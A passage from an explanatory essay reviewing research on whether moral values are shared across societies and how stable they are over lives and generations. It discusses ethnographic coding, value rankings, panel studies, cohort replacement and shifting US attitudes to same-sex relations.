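| Returning favours and injuries | 151 | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (software: also generosity) | 101 | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deferring to superiors | 133 | 58% | 92% | 84% |
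| Dividing disputed goods fairly | 17 | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respecting property | 218 | 90% | 85% | 78% |

Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the software overestimates how common the values are. They argue that it probably does so by a similar amount in the 196 new societies, so the seven values should be about as common there as in the original 60. That is reasonable, because the percentages of moral words barely differ between the two groups. But the similar percentages show only that anthropologists discuss the same subjects in both. Counting words cannot show whether the people described admire a brave man or think him a fool, so the evidence for near-unanimous approval still depends on the 60 societies whose texts people read by hand.

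The regional differences were small. Words about heroism made up 0.91% of the text on European societies and 0.27% on North American ones. Words about deference ranged from 0.13% in South America to 0.38% in Oceania. For each of the seven values, region accounted for at most about 6% of the variation between paragraphs, and some of that may reflect what anthropologists chose to study in each place.

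When Alfano and colleagues read some of the paragraphs themselves, they found apparent counter-examples. The !Kung San of southern Africa did not value fighting, and their heroes were healers. One anthropologist reported that the Navajo think every debt must be repaid, while another reported that they give help freely and feel no duty to return it. Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other, as a sign of self-reliance.

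Alfano and colleagues think these cases show values competing with one another, and that none of the seven has been rejected outright. This is consistent with the theory, under which people condemn a cooperative act only when it gets in the way of some larger cooperation. But unless researchers specify beforehand which cooperation is larger, they can explain almost any condemnation this way. In a comment published with the 2019 study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban offered India's ban on killing cows as a moral rule unrelated to cooperation. Curry and colleagues answered that people might regard cows as family, as symbols of their group, as deserving gratitude or as signs of wealth, but because the theory can fit the ban in all four ways, it can't be said to have predicted it.

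Starting from a list of seven values also means that coders find only what is on the list. Another commentator, the psychologist Paul Bloom, pointed out that people everywhere seem to care about sex, the treatment of the dead and unprovoked punches. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* describes a way to avoid this problem by starting with traditional lists of acts thought to bring divine punishment and seeing which categories emerge. Societies may also disagree about which matters are moral. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin, 2021) reviews research in which people in India and Brazil moralised actions that Westerners treated as conventions or personal choices.

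### A ranking that recurs across nations

A bolder claim is that people in different nations rank values in much the same order. Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi tested it in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures* (2001), using questionnaires based on Schwartz's ten values. They had representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, as well as samples of schoolteachers from 56 nations and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism generally ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or more with the ranking for all nations together (1 would be perfect agreement).

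This is better evidence for shared priorities than the ethnographic work, which recorded only whether people approved of something. Still, teachers and students are more educated than most people in their countries, and people may overstate how much they care about kindness and understate how much they want power. Rankings with a correlation of 0.80 can also differ greatly. If a nation's ranking of ten values differed from the original order only by swapping the first and fifth, the rank correlation would still be 0.81.

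### How nations can differ and still overlap

Averages are a poor guide to how much individuals in two countries differ. *A New Way to Look at the Data* (Hanel, Maio and Manstead, 2019) compared groups of people on 22 measures, including values, moral attitudes and trust, using data from more than 86,000 people grouped by country, age, sex, education, income and religion. On average, two groups were more than 90% similar.

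Other researchers regularly report statistically significant differences between nations, and both findings can be true. A significance test asks whether the gap between two averages is larger than chance would usually produce in samples of that size. Overlap measures how much of the two groups' answers coincide. If scores in both nations follow bell curves with the same spread, then

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

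where *d* is the gap between the averages in standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If two nations differ by 0.2 standard deviations in how much they value security, their distributions overlap by 92%. A person picked at random from the higher-scoring nation would outscore a person picked at random from the other only about 56 times in 100. Yet if researchers surveyed 1,000 people in each nation, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 100,000 surveys. With 50 people in each, the same gap would not be statistically significant.

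A small gap can still matter at the extremes. In this example, 2.3% of people in the lower-scoring nation score at least two standard deviations above that nation's average, and 3.6% of people in the other nation reach the same score. A movement that appealed only to people who care intensely about security would therefore have over 50% more potential recruits in the higher-scoring nation.

### Accidents, and wrongs committed elsewhere

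People who agree that theft is wrong may still disagree about who deserves blame for it. Courts in Europe and the United States would distinguish a thief from someone who takes a neighbour's bag thinking it is his own, and many psychologists assumed that people everywhere would do the same. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested this assumption in eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners, and in two Western communities. People in all ten gave some weight to intentions and circumstances, but Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the two Western groups gave them more weight. Barrett and colleagues also found cases in which intentions made no difference.

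People can understand the difference between an accident and a deliberate wrong even when they expect both to bring disaster. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) examines how people in Madagascar respond to incest. The Malagasy expect catastrophe even when the couple did not know they were related. Innocent people suffer the punishment, and the whole community must repair the damage. But the Malagasy distinguish accidents from deliberate acts when they discuss other wrongs, and even incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that people are thinking both about who is to blame and about what incest would do to society. A researcher who asks only "how bad was this?" may get an answer about blame or about the harm to society.

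*Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) examined whether people think a wrong is equally bad wherever and whenever it happens. The researchers read seven short stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and urban California. The stories included a man beating his wife without provocation, a man cheating a stranger at market and a rape. On average, about 95% of participants called each act bad or extremely bad. The researchers then asked how bad each act would be if it had happened long ago or far away in another society, or if a local authority had said it was "not bad".

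In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely when they were distant in time or place. An authority's approval clearly had the same effect in four of them. Ukrainian villagers softened their judgements a great deal, Fijian villagers on Yasawa much less, and Californians were in between. People generally still thought the distant acts were bad. Some may have assumed that circumstances were different long ago, or answered as they imagined people in that time or place would. Fessler and colleagues doubt the second explanation, partly because the effect varied so much from story to story.

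### A shared tendency that few would call a virtue

People might not defend a tendency even if it is found almost everywhere. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play an online prisoner's dilemma game. Each player had ten units of money and chose how many to give to a partner, who received double. If both gave everything, both ended with 20, and if neither gave anything, both kept 10. But a player ended with more by giving nothing, whatever the partner did.

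Players gave more to partners from their own country than to foreigners or to people whose nationality they did not know. The difference was statistically significant in 39 of the 42 countries and went in the same direction in the other three. It was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations, and was no larger when players expected their choices to become public. Overall generosity varied more across countries, with the average share of the money that players gave ranging from 34% in Japan to 49% in Bolivia.

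Most players divided hypothetical money, although real payments made no clear difference in the three countries where the researchers tried them. Romano and colleagues also note that earlier research in less industrialised societies found more variation in how far people favour their own group, so the uniformity may not extend beyond modern nations. They warn that this favouritism may make it harder for countries to work together to contain a pandemic or protect the environment. Favouring one's own group may be close to universal, but nobody has shown that people would endorse it on reflection.

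### Who counts, and which value wins

Favouring compatriots is also one way of helping one's group, which Curry and colleagues count among their seven universal values. But societies can agree that people should help their group and disagree about who belongs to it. Two societies could both value loyalty, for example, while one took in refugees and the other drove them away. The instructions for coding respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that raided its neighbours could still be coded as respecting property if it condemned theft within the group. Earlier surveys that Curry and colleagues cite found at least moderate loyalty to the local community in 77 of 83 societies, but at least moderate loyalty within the ethnic group in only 45 of 86.

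Societies can also share a list of values but disagree about what to do when two of them conflict. In a comment on the 2019 study, the philosopher David Wong notes that Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, said a son should follow what is right over his father. Both men valued family and justice, but they gave opposite advice. Curry and colleagues could not measure how strongly societies held each value or how they resolved such conflicts. They had the impression that some societies put family above the wider group while others did the reverse, and that a duty of revenge outweighed group harmony in some places but not in others.

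The evidence makes it hard to argue that societies share no values at all. But nobody could use it to predict how a particular society treats strangers, thieves or disobedient sons, and people most often need guidance on questions like these.

### From places to periods

Nearly all of this evidence compares places, so it bears only indirectly on whether values last. If societies that separated thousands of years ago approve of the same behaviour, either their common ancestors did too or each came to approve of it independently. Either explanation would suggest that the approval will probably last as long as people face the same problems. But trade, missionaries and empires can also spread a rule within a few generations, so a shared rule may be recent. Choosing 60 scattered societies makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

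The Yasawans who listened to Fessler's stories were contemporaries of the Californians, with just as long a history behind them, so small-scale societies like theirs shouldn't be treated as a record of how everyone once lived. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the weight industrialised societies give to intentions may come from fairly recent norms. Because that is a claim about history, a stronger test would be to check whether older laws and court records from those same societies paid less attention to intentions.

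These methods could also miss a large change. Adults in Middletown valued obedience less in 1978 than in the 1920s, but they did not come to disapprove of it. A coder who recorded only approval or disapproval would probably have recorded the same result both times. Schwartz and Bardi's rankings could reveal a change in priorities only if researchers repeated them in the same countries. Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared repeated surveys and found that countries' values have been growing further apart.

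## Measuring whether a person's values last

The most direct way to find out whether a person's values last is to ask them the same questions again years later. Researchers call a study that does this with many people a *panel*, and they can use it to see who changed and in which direction.

### Three kinds of stability

Panel researchers measure stability in three ways. *Rank-order stability* is how closely people keep their positions relative to one another on a value. *Mean-level change* is a rise or fall in the average importance a group gives to a value. Researchers can also check whether a person still ranks values in the same order, such as kindness first and power last.

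Suppose Ruth, Tom and Lena rate the importance of security at 3, 4 and 5 out of 7 in their twenties, and at 4, 5 and 6 in their forties. Their order is the same, so rank-order stability is perfect, but the average has risen by a point. Ruth also rated excitement at 5 in her twenties and at 2 in her forties. She now ranks security above excitement, although her rank among the three on security has not changed.

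Leijen and colleagues measured all three in 1,599 Dutch people who answered the same questions about values in seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. Across nine values, the rank-order correlation between the first and last answers averaged 0.44, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank relative to other people. Each person's own ranking of the values was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.61 between 2008 and 2020. But for a quarter of the sample that correlation was below 0.47, and a few people almost reversed their ranking.

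The measures can give different results for the same value. The average importance of conformity did not change significantly in any generation, yet its rank-order correlation was only 0.43. Either many people's ratings of conformity rose and fell in ways that cancelled out, or their answers contained a lot of noise.

### How noisy answers look like change

People misread questions, answer in a bad mood or hesitate between a 5 and a 6. Such measurement error lowers the correlation between two surveys even if nobody's values change. If the noise is equally large in both surveys and unrelated between them, then

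observed correlation = reliability × true correlation

where reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from real differences between people. With a reliability of 0.6, a population whose values never changed would show a correlation of 0.6.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier research in which people's value scores correlated at only 0.75 over six weeks. Few people could have changed their values much in that time, so most of the difference from a perfect correlation is probably measurement noise.

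The twelve-year correlation of 0.44 in the Dutch panel therefore makes values look less stable than they are. Leijen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.53 after just one year, so most of the drop below a perfect correlation of 1 appeared within the first year. If every survey had about the same amount of noise, dividing the twelve-year figure by the one-year figure cancels it out. The result, 0.44/0.53 or about 0.83, is a rough estimate of how stable people's real positions were over the next eleven years.

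### A test with three answers

With only two surveys, nobody can tell a lasting change from a passing one. Someone who agreed in 2008 that a working mother can be as close to her children as a mother who stays at home, and disagreed in 2010, might have changed their mind for good or only temporarily. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, use a third answer to distinguish these possibilities.

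They compare two accounts of how people answer. In the *settled dispositions* model, each person has a lasting baseline, and their answers wander around it and return. In the *active updating* model, each change becomes the new starting point. Kiley and Vaisey predict the third answer from the other two:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant, β measures how predictable the third answer is, and φ is the share of the prediction that comes from the second answer. If people have settled baselines, the first and second answers measure the baseline equally well, so φ should be 0.5. If people update, the second answer contains all the useful information in the first, so φ should be 1.

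Let r₁₂ stand for the correlation between people's first and second answers, with r₁₃ and r₂₃ defined the same way. If all the answers have the same spread, the best weight for the second answer in predicting the third is (r₂₃ − r₁₂r₁₃)/(1 − r₁₂²), and the best weight for the first is (r₁₃ − r₁₂r₂₃)/(1 − r₁₂²). When all three correlations are 0.6, both weights are (0.6 − 0.36)/0.64 = 0.375, and φ is 0.5. Answers four years apart are then as strongly correlated as answers two years apart, which is what a fixed baseline would produce. If change lasts and accumulates, the correlation should fall with each step, to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 after two steps. The weight on the first answer is then zero, and φ is 1.

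| Correlation between neighbouring answers | Correlation between first and third answers | β | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

### Mostly settled opinions in America

Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They used answers from three groups of people, each interviewed three times between 2006 and 2014. Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 40% of the items showed no evidence of updating.

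One question was whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes had been noise or passing moods, about half of the 257, or 129 people, would have given the new answer again in the third survey. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey take the surplus of 18 as the number who showed lasting change. The true number may be about twice that, because some people who changed for good would be among the expected 129. If *x* people changed for good and half of the rest repeated their new answer by chance, then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147, and *x* is 37, which is still less than 2% of the sample.

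Changes lasted more often when something outside the person reinforced them. Someone who starts going to church makes friends there, and someone who buys a gun still has it two years later. Confidence in the executive branch of the federal government had the highest φ, but mainly because people were judging a different administration after the presidency passed from George W. Bush to Barack Obama. Views on gay rights also showed lasting change on all six items, during years of constant political and public debate on the subject. Age mattered for only a minority of items. For example, all the evidence of updating on whether most people can be trusted came from people aged 30 or under. People over 30 were more likely to change their views for good on whether ageing parents should live with their children.

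Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a different statistical method, which uses all three answers instead of only predicting the last. They treated each question in each of the three groups as a separate case, for a total of 536. A settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and an updating model in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. The settled model fitted better in all three groups for 69 questions, and the updating model for only three, which asked about reading a newspaper, keeping a gun at home and going to a bar.

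People count as "settled" in this sense if their answers return to a personal average, even if the answers vary each time. Someone with no opinion who picks answers at random would also count. Kiley and Vaisey found that answers about racial stereotypes were so inconsistent that it would be hard to call those views either settled or updating.

### What four years can miss

Each group in the American survey took part for only four years, and Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that measurement error pushes φ towards 0.5. The effect can be large. In a population where all real change lasts and people's true positions correlate at 0.9 from one survey to the next, questions with a reliability of 0.6 would produce answers that correlate at 0.54 between neighbouring surveys and 0.49 between the first and third. The test would give a φ of about 0.59, within the range that Kiley and Vaisey found for most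 items, even though nobody in this population has a settled baseline.

The test also cannot detect a change that everyone shares. If every American had moved one point towards approving of working mothers, the constant α would have absorbed the shift and φ would have stayed the same. For the same reason, the test would miss Ruth, Tom and Lena's growing attachment to security.

In *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) analysed six long-running panels from Britain, Australia, the United States, Switzerland and Germany. Across 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits, Lersch found strong evidence that people keep changing in lasting ways throughout life. These changes were small compared with the stable differences between people, and answers also fluctuated a great deal from year to year.

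The results conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. If the Dutch estimate of 0.83 over eleven years reflects a steady drift, people's real positions would still correlate at about 0.93 after four years. With questions as noisy as the Dutch ones, Kiley and Vaisey's test would then give a φ of about 0.53, which is very hard to distinguish from 0.5. Over the forty years from age 25 to 65, the same drift would lower the correlation to about 0.5. It is unknown whether the drift would continue that long, since people might instead drift for a decade and then return.

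Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, blame the dispute on researchers comparing competing models to decide whether people change, instead of asking how much. In a later version of the paper, Edelmann and colleagues describe the field as having converged on low rates of lasting change in adulthood for most attitudes, beliefs, values and practices, although even a low rate can add up over a lifetime.

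Two German panels show how short studies can also get the direction of change wrong. One of them, described in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023), followed 242 peace activists and sympathisers from 1999 to 2017, from about age 28 to about 46. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average importance they gave to openness to change fell from 4.76 to 4.58 over the first ten years and then returned to 4.76. A study covering only those first ten years would have found a decline, which researchers might have expected to continue into old age.

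The other panel covered 7,833 people from the German general population between 1990 and 2016, although only 22% gave answers spanning the whole period. In both panels, self-transcendence and conservation values became more important with age, while self-enhancement values became less important. In the general population, most of the change happened between people's mid-twenties and mid-thirties.

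Part of the rise in conservation may come from how the survey of the general population measured it, which was by asking how important it was to have a happy partnership and to have children. People who start families in those years might well give higher answers without caring more about order or custom. But the activists were asked about social order, politeness and respect for tradition, and their average also rose, from 4.67 to 5.16, so family life is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

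### Growing older or growing up in another time

In the Dutch panel, Leijen and colleagues found the most change among the youngest generation, people born between 1980 and 1992. Their rank-order correlation over the twelve years averaged 0.34, compared with 0.47 for people born between 1946 and 1964. They came to care less about stimulation and power, and more about benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security. This evidence comes from only 106 people, and noise could explain part of the difference. But the changes in their averages resemble those in Germany, and random noise would not shift a whole group in one direction.

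The pattern for hedonism was different. The youngest generation valued pleasure and comfort much more than the oldest did, but how much each generation valued them did not change significantly over twelve years. Leijen and colleagues conclude that older people care less about pleasure because they grew up in a different time, not because they have aged.

Leijen and colleagues kept only people who answered all seven surveys, about a quarter of those who answered in 2008, and these people were older and slightly better educated than the rest. Smallenbroek and Stanciu analysed the same panel but included 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, who took part about three times on average, and used data only up to 2019 to avoid the pandemic. They found similar differences between age groups for most values, but attributed most of these to age, whereas Leijen and colleagues had attributed them to generation.

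Anyone aged 60 in 2010 was born around 1950. Because age and year of survey determine year of birth, a researcher must assume something about one of the three to estimate the effects of the others, and more data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. Following people from 25 to 65 would show how they changed, but a researcher could still confuse the effects of ageing with those of the events they lived through.

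The two teams also assigned the same questions to different values. Leijen and colleagues counted "freedom" as self-direction and "a world of beauty" as universalism, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu counted freedom as universalism and a world of beauty as stimulation. So when they disagree about whether self-direction rose among the young, they are partly measuring different things. Their agreement elsewhere is more convincing because they reached it despite these differences in method.

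Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that about half of the variation in the Dutch answers was within individuals, but calling this value change, as they do, overstates how much people changed. Each person's own trend over time explained only 1 to 2% of the variation, so nearly all the variation within individuals came from answers that rose and fell with no consistent direction. In the German panels, these trends mostly explained 3 to 6%, reaching 10% for conservation in the general population.

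### Whether the most important values last longest

An average can hide a difference between the values someone lives by and those they rarely think about. *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits* (Lake, Bardi and colleagues, 2024) examined this in 2,875 Australians who ranked their values in 2017 and again in 2019. People tend to rate every value as important, so the researchers showed participants five values at a time and asked which mattered most and which least.

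People's scores for 20 values in 2017 and 2019 correlated at 0.55 on average. Lake and colleagues then calculated the correlation at different levels of importance. It averaged 0.77 around the 80th percentile, among people who gave a value more weight than most, but only about 0.35 around the 20th. The gap was especially large for power over resources, meaning wealth and material control, where the correlations were 0.92 and 0.25. People who cared a great deal about money in 2017 nearly always still did in 2019, while those who cared little about it changed much more.

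Lake and colleagues suggest that this pattern arises because repeatedly acting on a value strengthens it and makes it harder to change. They cannot confirm this, because they did not track what people did between measurements. Another possible explanation is that people know their top values and answer carelessly about the rest. The researchers think this is unlikely. If it were true, stability would drop sharply below the top values and then stay flat, but for most values it declined steadily as importance fell.

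The percentiles compare people with one another, so they only indirectly show what each person ranks first. Someone could care more about public image than 80% of Australians and still put it near the bottom of their own list. Benevolence and security, which the sample ranked highest, were also exceptions to the pattern. For benevolence, or caring about people close to oneself, the correlation was 0.50 at both the 20th and the 80th percentiles. Lake and colleagues suggest that social pressure to be kind is so strong that people act kindly whether or not kindness is a high priority. The values that most people put first may therefore be no more stable in the people who hold them most strongly.

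### Values and attitudes within one life

If general values underlie particular attitudes, people's values should tend to change before their attitudes do. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) tests this with 1,044 Dutch people between 2008 and 2020, using their attitudes to euthanasia, income equality, marriage and foreigners. The method separates each person's usual level from temporary departures from it, so researchers can test whether someone who values tradition or equality more than usual in one survey later changes their view of marriage or incomes.

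The study found effects in both directions. Values seemed to influence attitudes more than attitudes influenced values, but all the effects were small, and most concerned marriage and income equality. This is weak support for the idea that values underlie attitudes. Even when values change before attitudes, they may not be the cause, because an event such as a divorce could change a person's values quickly and their view of marriage more slowly.

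The panel studies give little sign that deep values last longer than the opinions built on them. Kiley and Vaisey found that Americans' opinions on abortion, gender roles and civil liberties were mostly settled by early adulthood. Young Dutch adults, meanwhile, gradually changed their general values, giving more weight to security and less to excitement. Since a particular opinion can last as long as a general value, the fact that something has lasted is poor evidence that it is deep.

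In the American data, Kiley and Vaisey found only a few private opinions that showed lasting change with no public controversy that seemed to explain it. These exceptions included opinions on whether children should obey or think for themselves and on the ideal number of children. They suggest that having children may change people's minds about both, although only a small proportion of people changed their views during the survey.

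None of these panels included questions about why people valued something, so they provide little evidence about depth in the final sense. Ruth may rate security higher in her forties because she now wants it for its own sake, or because she now has children, whom she would always have wanted to protect. Asking her again after her children leave home would help to decide between these explanations. If her score fell back, the cause was probably her circumstances, and if it stayed high, the value itself more likely changed. The German panels cannot yet show which is more common, because they stop when people are in their forties and many still have children at home.

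## Measuring whether a population's values change

Panels follow the same people, so they miss how a society changes when some of its members die and others grow up. To measure this, researchers ask a new random sample the same question every year or two. Most of the General Social Survey works this way, and it has tracked some American opinions since the early 1970s. Repeated samples can show that a population has changed, but not directly whether any individual in it has.

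### Age, period and cohort

Researchers sort the possible causes of such a change into three kinds. An *age effect* is a change that comes with growing older, whatever the year. A *period effect* is a change that events cause in people of all ages at roughly the same time, as a war or a recession might. A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between people born at different times, usually because they grew up under different conditions.

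Suppose that in every survey, support for some practice is 5 percentage points higher among people born ten years later, while support within each birth group stays the same from one survey to the next. Differences between generations could explain this pattern, but two other explanations fit it equally well.

| Explanation | Effect of growing ten years older | Effect of ten years passing | Effect of being born ten years later |
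|---|---|---|---|
| Generations differ | 0 | 0 | +5 |
| Events cancel out ageing | −5 | +5 | 0 |
| A mixture | −2 | +2 | +3 |

All three explanations predict the same level of support for every age group in every survey. This happens because a person's year of birth is the year of the survey minus their age. For any number *s*,

s × age − s × year of survey + s × year of birth = 0

A researcher can therefore raise the age and cohort slopes by *s* and lower the period slope by *s* without changing the fit, as *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) explains. *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019) adds that changing the statistical model or the width of the age groups doesn't solve the problem.

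The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If generations differ, support will keep rising for decades as older people die, even if nothing else happens. If events have been cancelling out the effect of ageing, support will stop rising as soon as those events stop.

Researchers can still learn some things without an added assumption. According to *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models* (2019), only the straight-line parts of the three effects are inseparable. If support jumps in one year among people of every age, a steady effect of ageing or of birth year can't explain the jump. Researchers can also make a weak assumption and work out the range of answers it allows, as *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China* (2026) does for lack of internet use. In the example above, someone who assumed that ageing never increases support and that later generations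 are never less supportive than earlier ones could conclude that the passing of ten years adds between 0 and 5 points.

### Splitting a rise into replacement and changed minds

Researchers can estimate how much of a change in a population's values came from *cohort replacement*, as older generations die and younger ones take their place, and how much came from people changing their minds. They don't need to know why anyone changed to do this.

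Suppose half of a country's adults were born before a certain year and half after it. In the first survey, 30% of the older group and 60% of the younger group support a practice, so overall support is 45%. By the second survey, the older group has shrunk to 20% of adults and the younger group has grown to 80%. Support has risen to 40% in the older group and 70% in the younger one, so overall support is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 70% = 64%.

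If nobody had changed their mind, the new shares would have produced support of 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 60 = 54%. Replacement therefore accounts for 9 of the 19 points. Changed minds account for the other 10, because support rose by 10 points in both groups and the average rise, weighted by the new shares, is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 10 = 10 points.

The choice of weights made no difference here because both groups changed by the same amount. If the older group had stayed at 30% while the younger group rose to 80%, overall support would have gone up by 25 points. Weighting by the later shares would attribute 16 of those points to changed minds and 9 to replacement, while weighting by the earlier shares would attribute 10 to changed minds and 15 to replacement. Anyone who reports such a split should say which weights they used.

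Broad groups cause another problem because people who have just turned 18 keep joining the younger group. If these newcomers are especially supportive, the group's average can rise even though none of its earlier members changed their minds. Using each person's exact year of birth greatly reduces this error.

### American attitudes to same-sex relations

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this kind of analysis to one of the largest shifts in American opinion. Since 1973, the General Social Survey has asked people what they think of sexual relations between two adults of the same sex. The share who answered "not wrong at all" was 11.8% in 1973, 13.6% in 1990 and 58.3% in 2018. Among those who chose one of the four main answers, the share who said "always wrong" first rose, from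 74% in 1973 to 78% in 1987, according to the raw counts on the survey's *homosex* page. By 2022, 63% said "not wrong at all" and 29% said "always wrong", according to an analysis by the political scientist Ryan Burge reported by Baptist News Global.

The polling company Gallup (2026) gives poll results since 2001 on whether gay or lesbian relations are morally acceptable, and since 1996 on whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages.

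| Year | General Social Survey: "not wrong at all" | Gallup: morally acceptable | Gallup: marriages should be valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 12% | – | – |
| 1990 | 14% | – | – |
| 1996 | – | – | 27% |
| 2014 | 49% | 58% | 55% |
| 2018 | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| 2022 | 63% | 71% | 71% |
| 2025 | – | 64% | 68% |
| 2026 | – | 62% | 65% |

To split the rise up to 2018, Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated how acceptance varied with survey year and birth year. They multiplied the survey-year slope by the length of the period to get the contribution of changed minds, and the birth-year slope by the change in average birth year to get the contribution of replacement. The two contributions don't add up exactly to the total because the method fits straight lines to an uneven rise.

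| Period | Total change (points) | Changed minds | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

Over the whole period, changed minds accounted for 58% of the rise and replacement for 37%. The sociologist Dawn Michelle Baunach had earlier found a similar split for same-sex marriage, attributing only about a third of the change since 1988 to replacement. She told KCUR (2013), a public radio station, that 13% of Americans approved of same-sex marriage in 1988 and that approval had quadrupled by 2010.

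Average acceptance was steady from 1973 to 1991 because two changes nearly cancelled out. Younger, more accepting people were replacing older ones, which raised the average, but acceptance within each generation was falling, which lowered it by almost the same amount. Kranjac and Wagmiller say that people became less accepting as they aged. Events in those years may also have made people of all ages less accepting, and the method can't distinguish these explanations. If ageing lowered acceptance by 0.1 points a year throughout, the true effect of passing time would be 0.7 points a year instead of the estimated 0.6, and each later year of birth would add 0.32 points instead of 0.42.

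The generations differed partly because they contained different kinds of people. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the contribution of generational replacement fell by 46%, while the contribution of people changing their minds stayed almost the same. But a person's view of same-sex relations might also affect whether they go to church or call themselves liberal, so the adjustment may remove some of the effect it is meant to explain.

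### The reversal since 2022

Support for same-sex marriage peaked at 71% in Gallup's polls of 2022 and 2023, then fell to 69%, 68% and 65% in the next three years. Each poll of about 1,000 people has a margin of error of 4 points, so the margin for the difference between two polls is nearly 6. A single drop from 71% to 65% would barely exceed that margin, but three falls in a row, along with a similar decline on the moral question, make a real change more likely. Burge puts the start of the stall earlier, reporting in *There's A Backlash Against Same-Sex Marriage Among Growing Group Of Christians* that support rose by 11 points between 2014 and 2018 and then slipped by one point over the next four years.

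Most of the decline was among Republicans. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) puts their support for same-sex marriage at 55% in 2022 and 37% in 2026, while support fell by 6 points among independents and stayed at 87% among Democrats. Some of the 18-point drop among Republicans could come from people joining or leaving the party rather than changing their minds. Someone who supports same-sex marriage and stops calling themselves a Republican lowers the party's average without changing their view. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders were pushing back against diversity programmes. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that legislators in at least 11 states had recently introduced measures calling for a ban, although most made little progress.

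Replacement is unlikely to have caused the decline, because young adults are still far more supportive than older ones. In 2026, 78% of people aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. Between 2002 and 2018, replacement raised acceptance of same-sex relations by about half a point a year. If it had the same effect on support for same-sex marriage from 2022 to 2026, it would have added about 2 points, and people's answers would have had to shift about 8 points against same-sex marriage to produce the 6-point fall.

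### Rapid change among settled adults

A large shift over decades requires little change in any short period, which helps explain how it can occur despite the evidence that most adults' answers return to a settled personal baseline. Between 2002 and 2018, people changing their minds added 21 points, or about 5 points every four years. In a four-year panel of 100 people, this could mean that five people changed their minds for good and the other 95 were as settled as Kiley and Vaisey describe.

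Attitudes toward same-sex relations are also an exception. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change on gay rights but little on most other opinions, so this case is weak evidence that values in general can change this fast. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, studied the change directly by interviewing the same Americans three times between 2008 and 2016. They say that opinion shifted too quickly for generational replacement to be the only cause.

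People who changed their minds often mentioned something that would continue to influence them. The Society Pages' *Same Sex Different Attitudes* describes a 2013 Pew Research Center poll in which about a third of those who had changed their minds said they knew someone gay. A quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought more about the issue. But people are not always good at explaining why they changed, and many who know someone gay never changed their minds.

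### Security in youth

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart proposed a theory of why generations come to differ in their values. As Mockaitis, Kumpikaitė-Valiūnienė and colleagues (2025) explain in *Between Past and Present*, it combines a *scarcity hypothesis*, that people give priority to whatever is in short supply, with a *socialisation hypothesis*, that people's values mostly reflect the conditions in which they grew up. On this theory, people who were often hungry as children tend to put order and material security first, even after becoming rich, while those who never had to worry about food or safety are freer to care about self-expression, meaning personal autonomy, tolerance and having a say.

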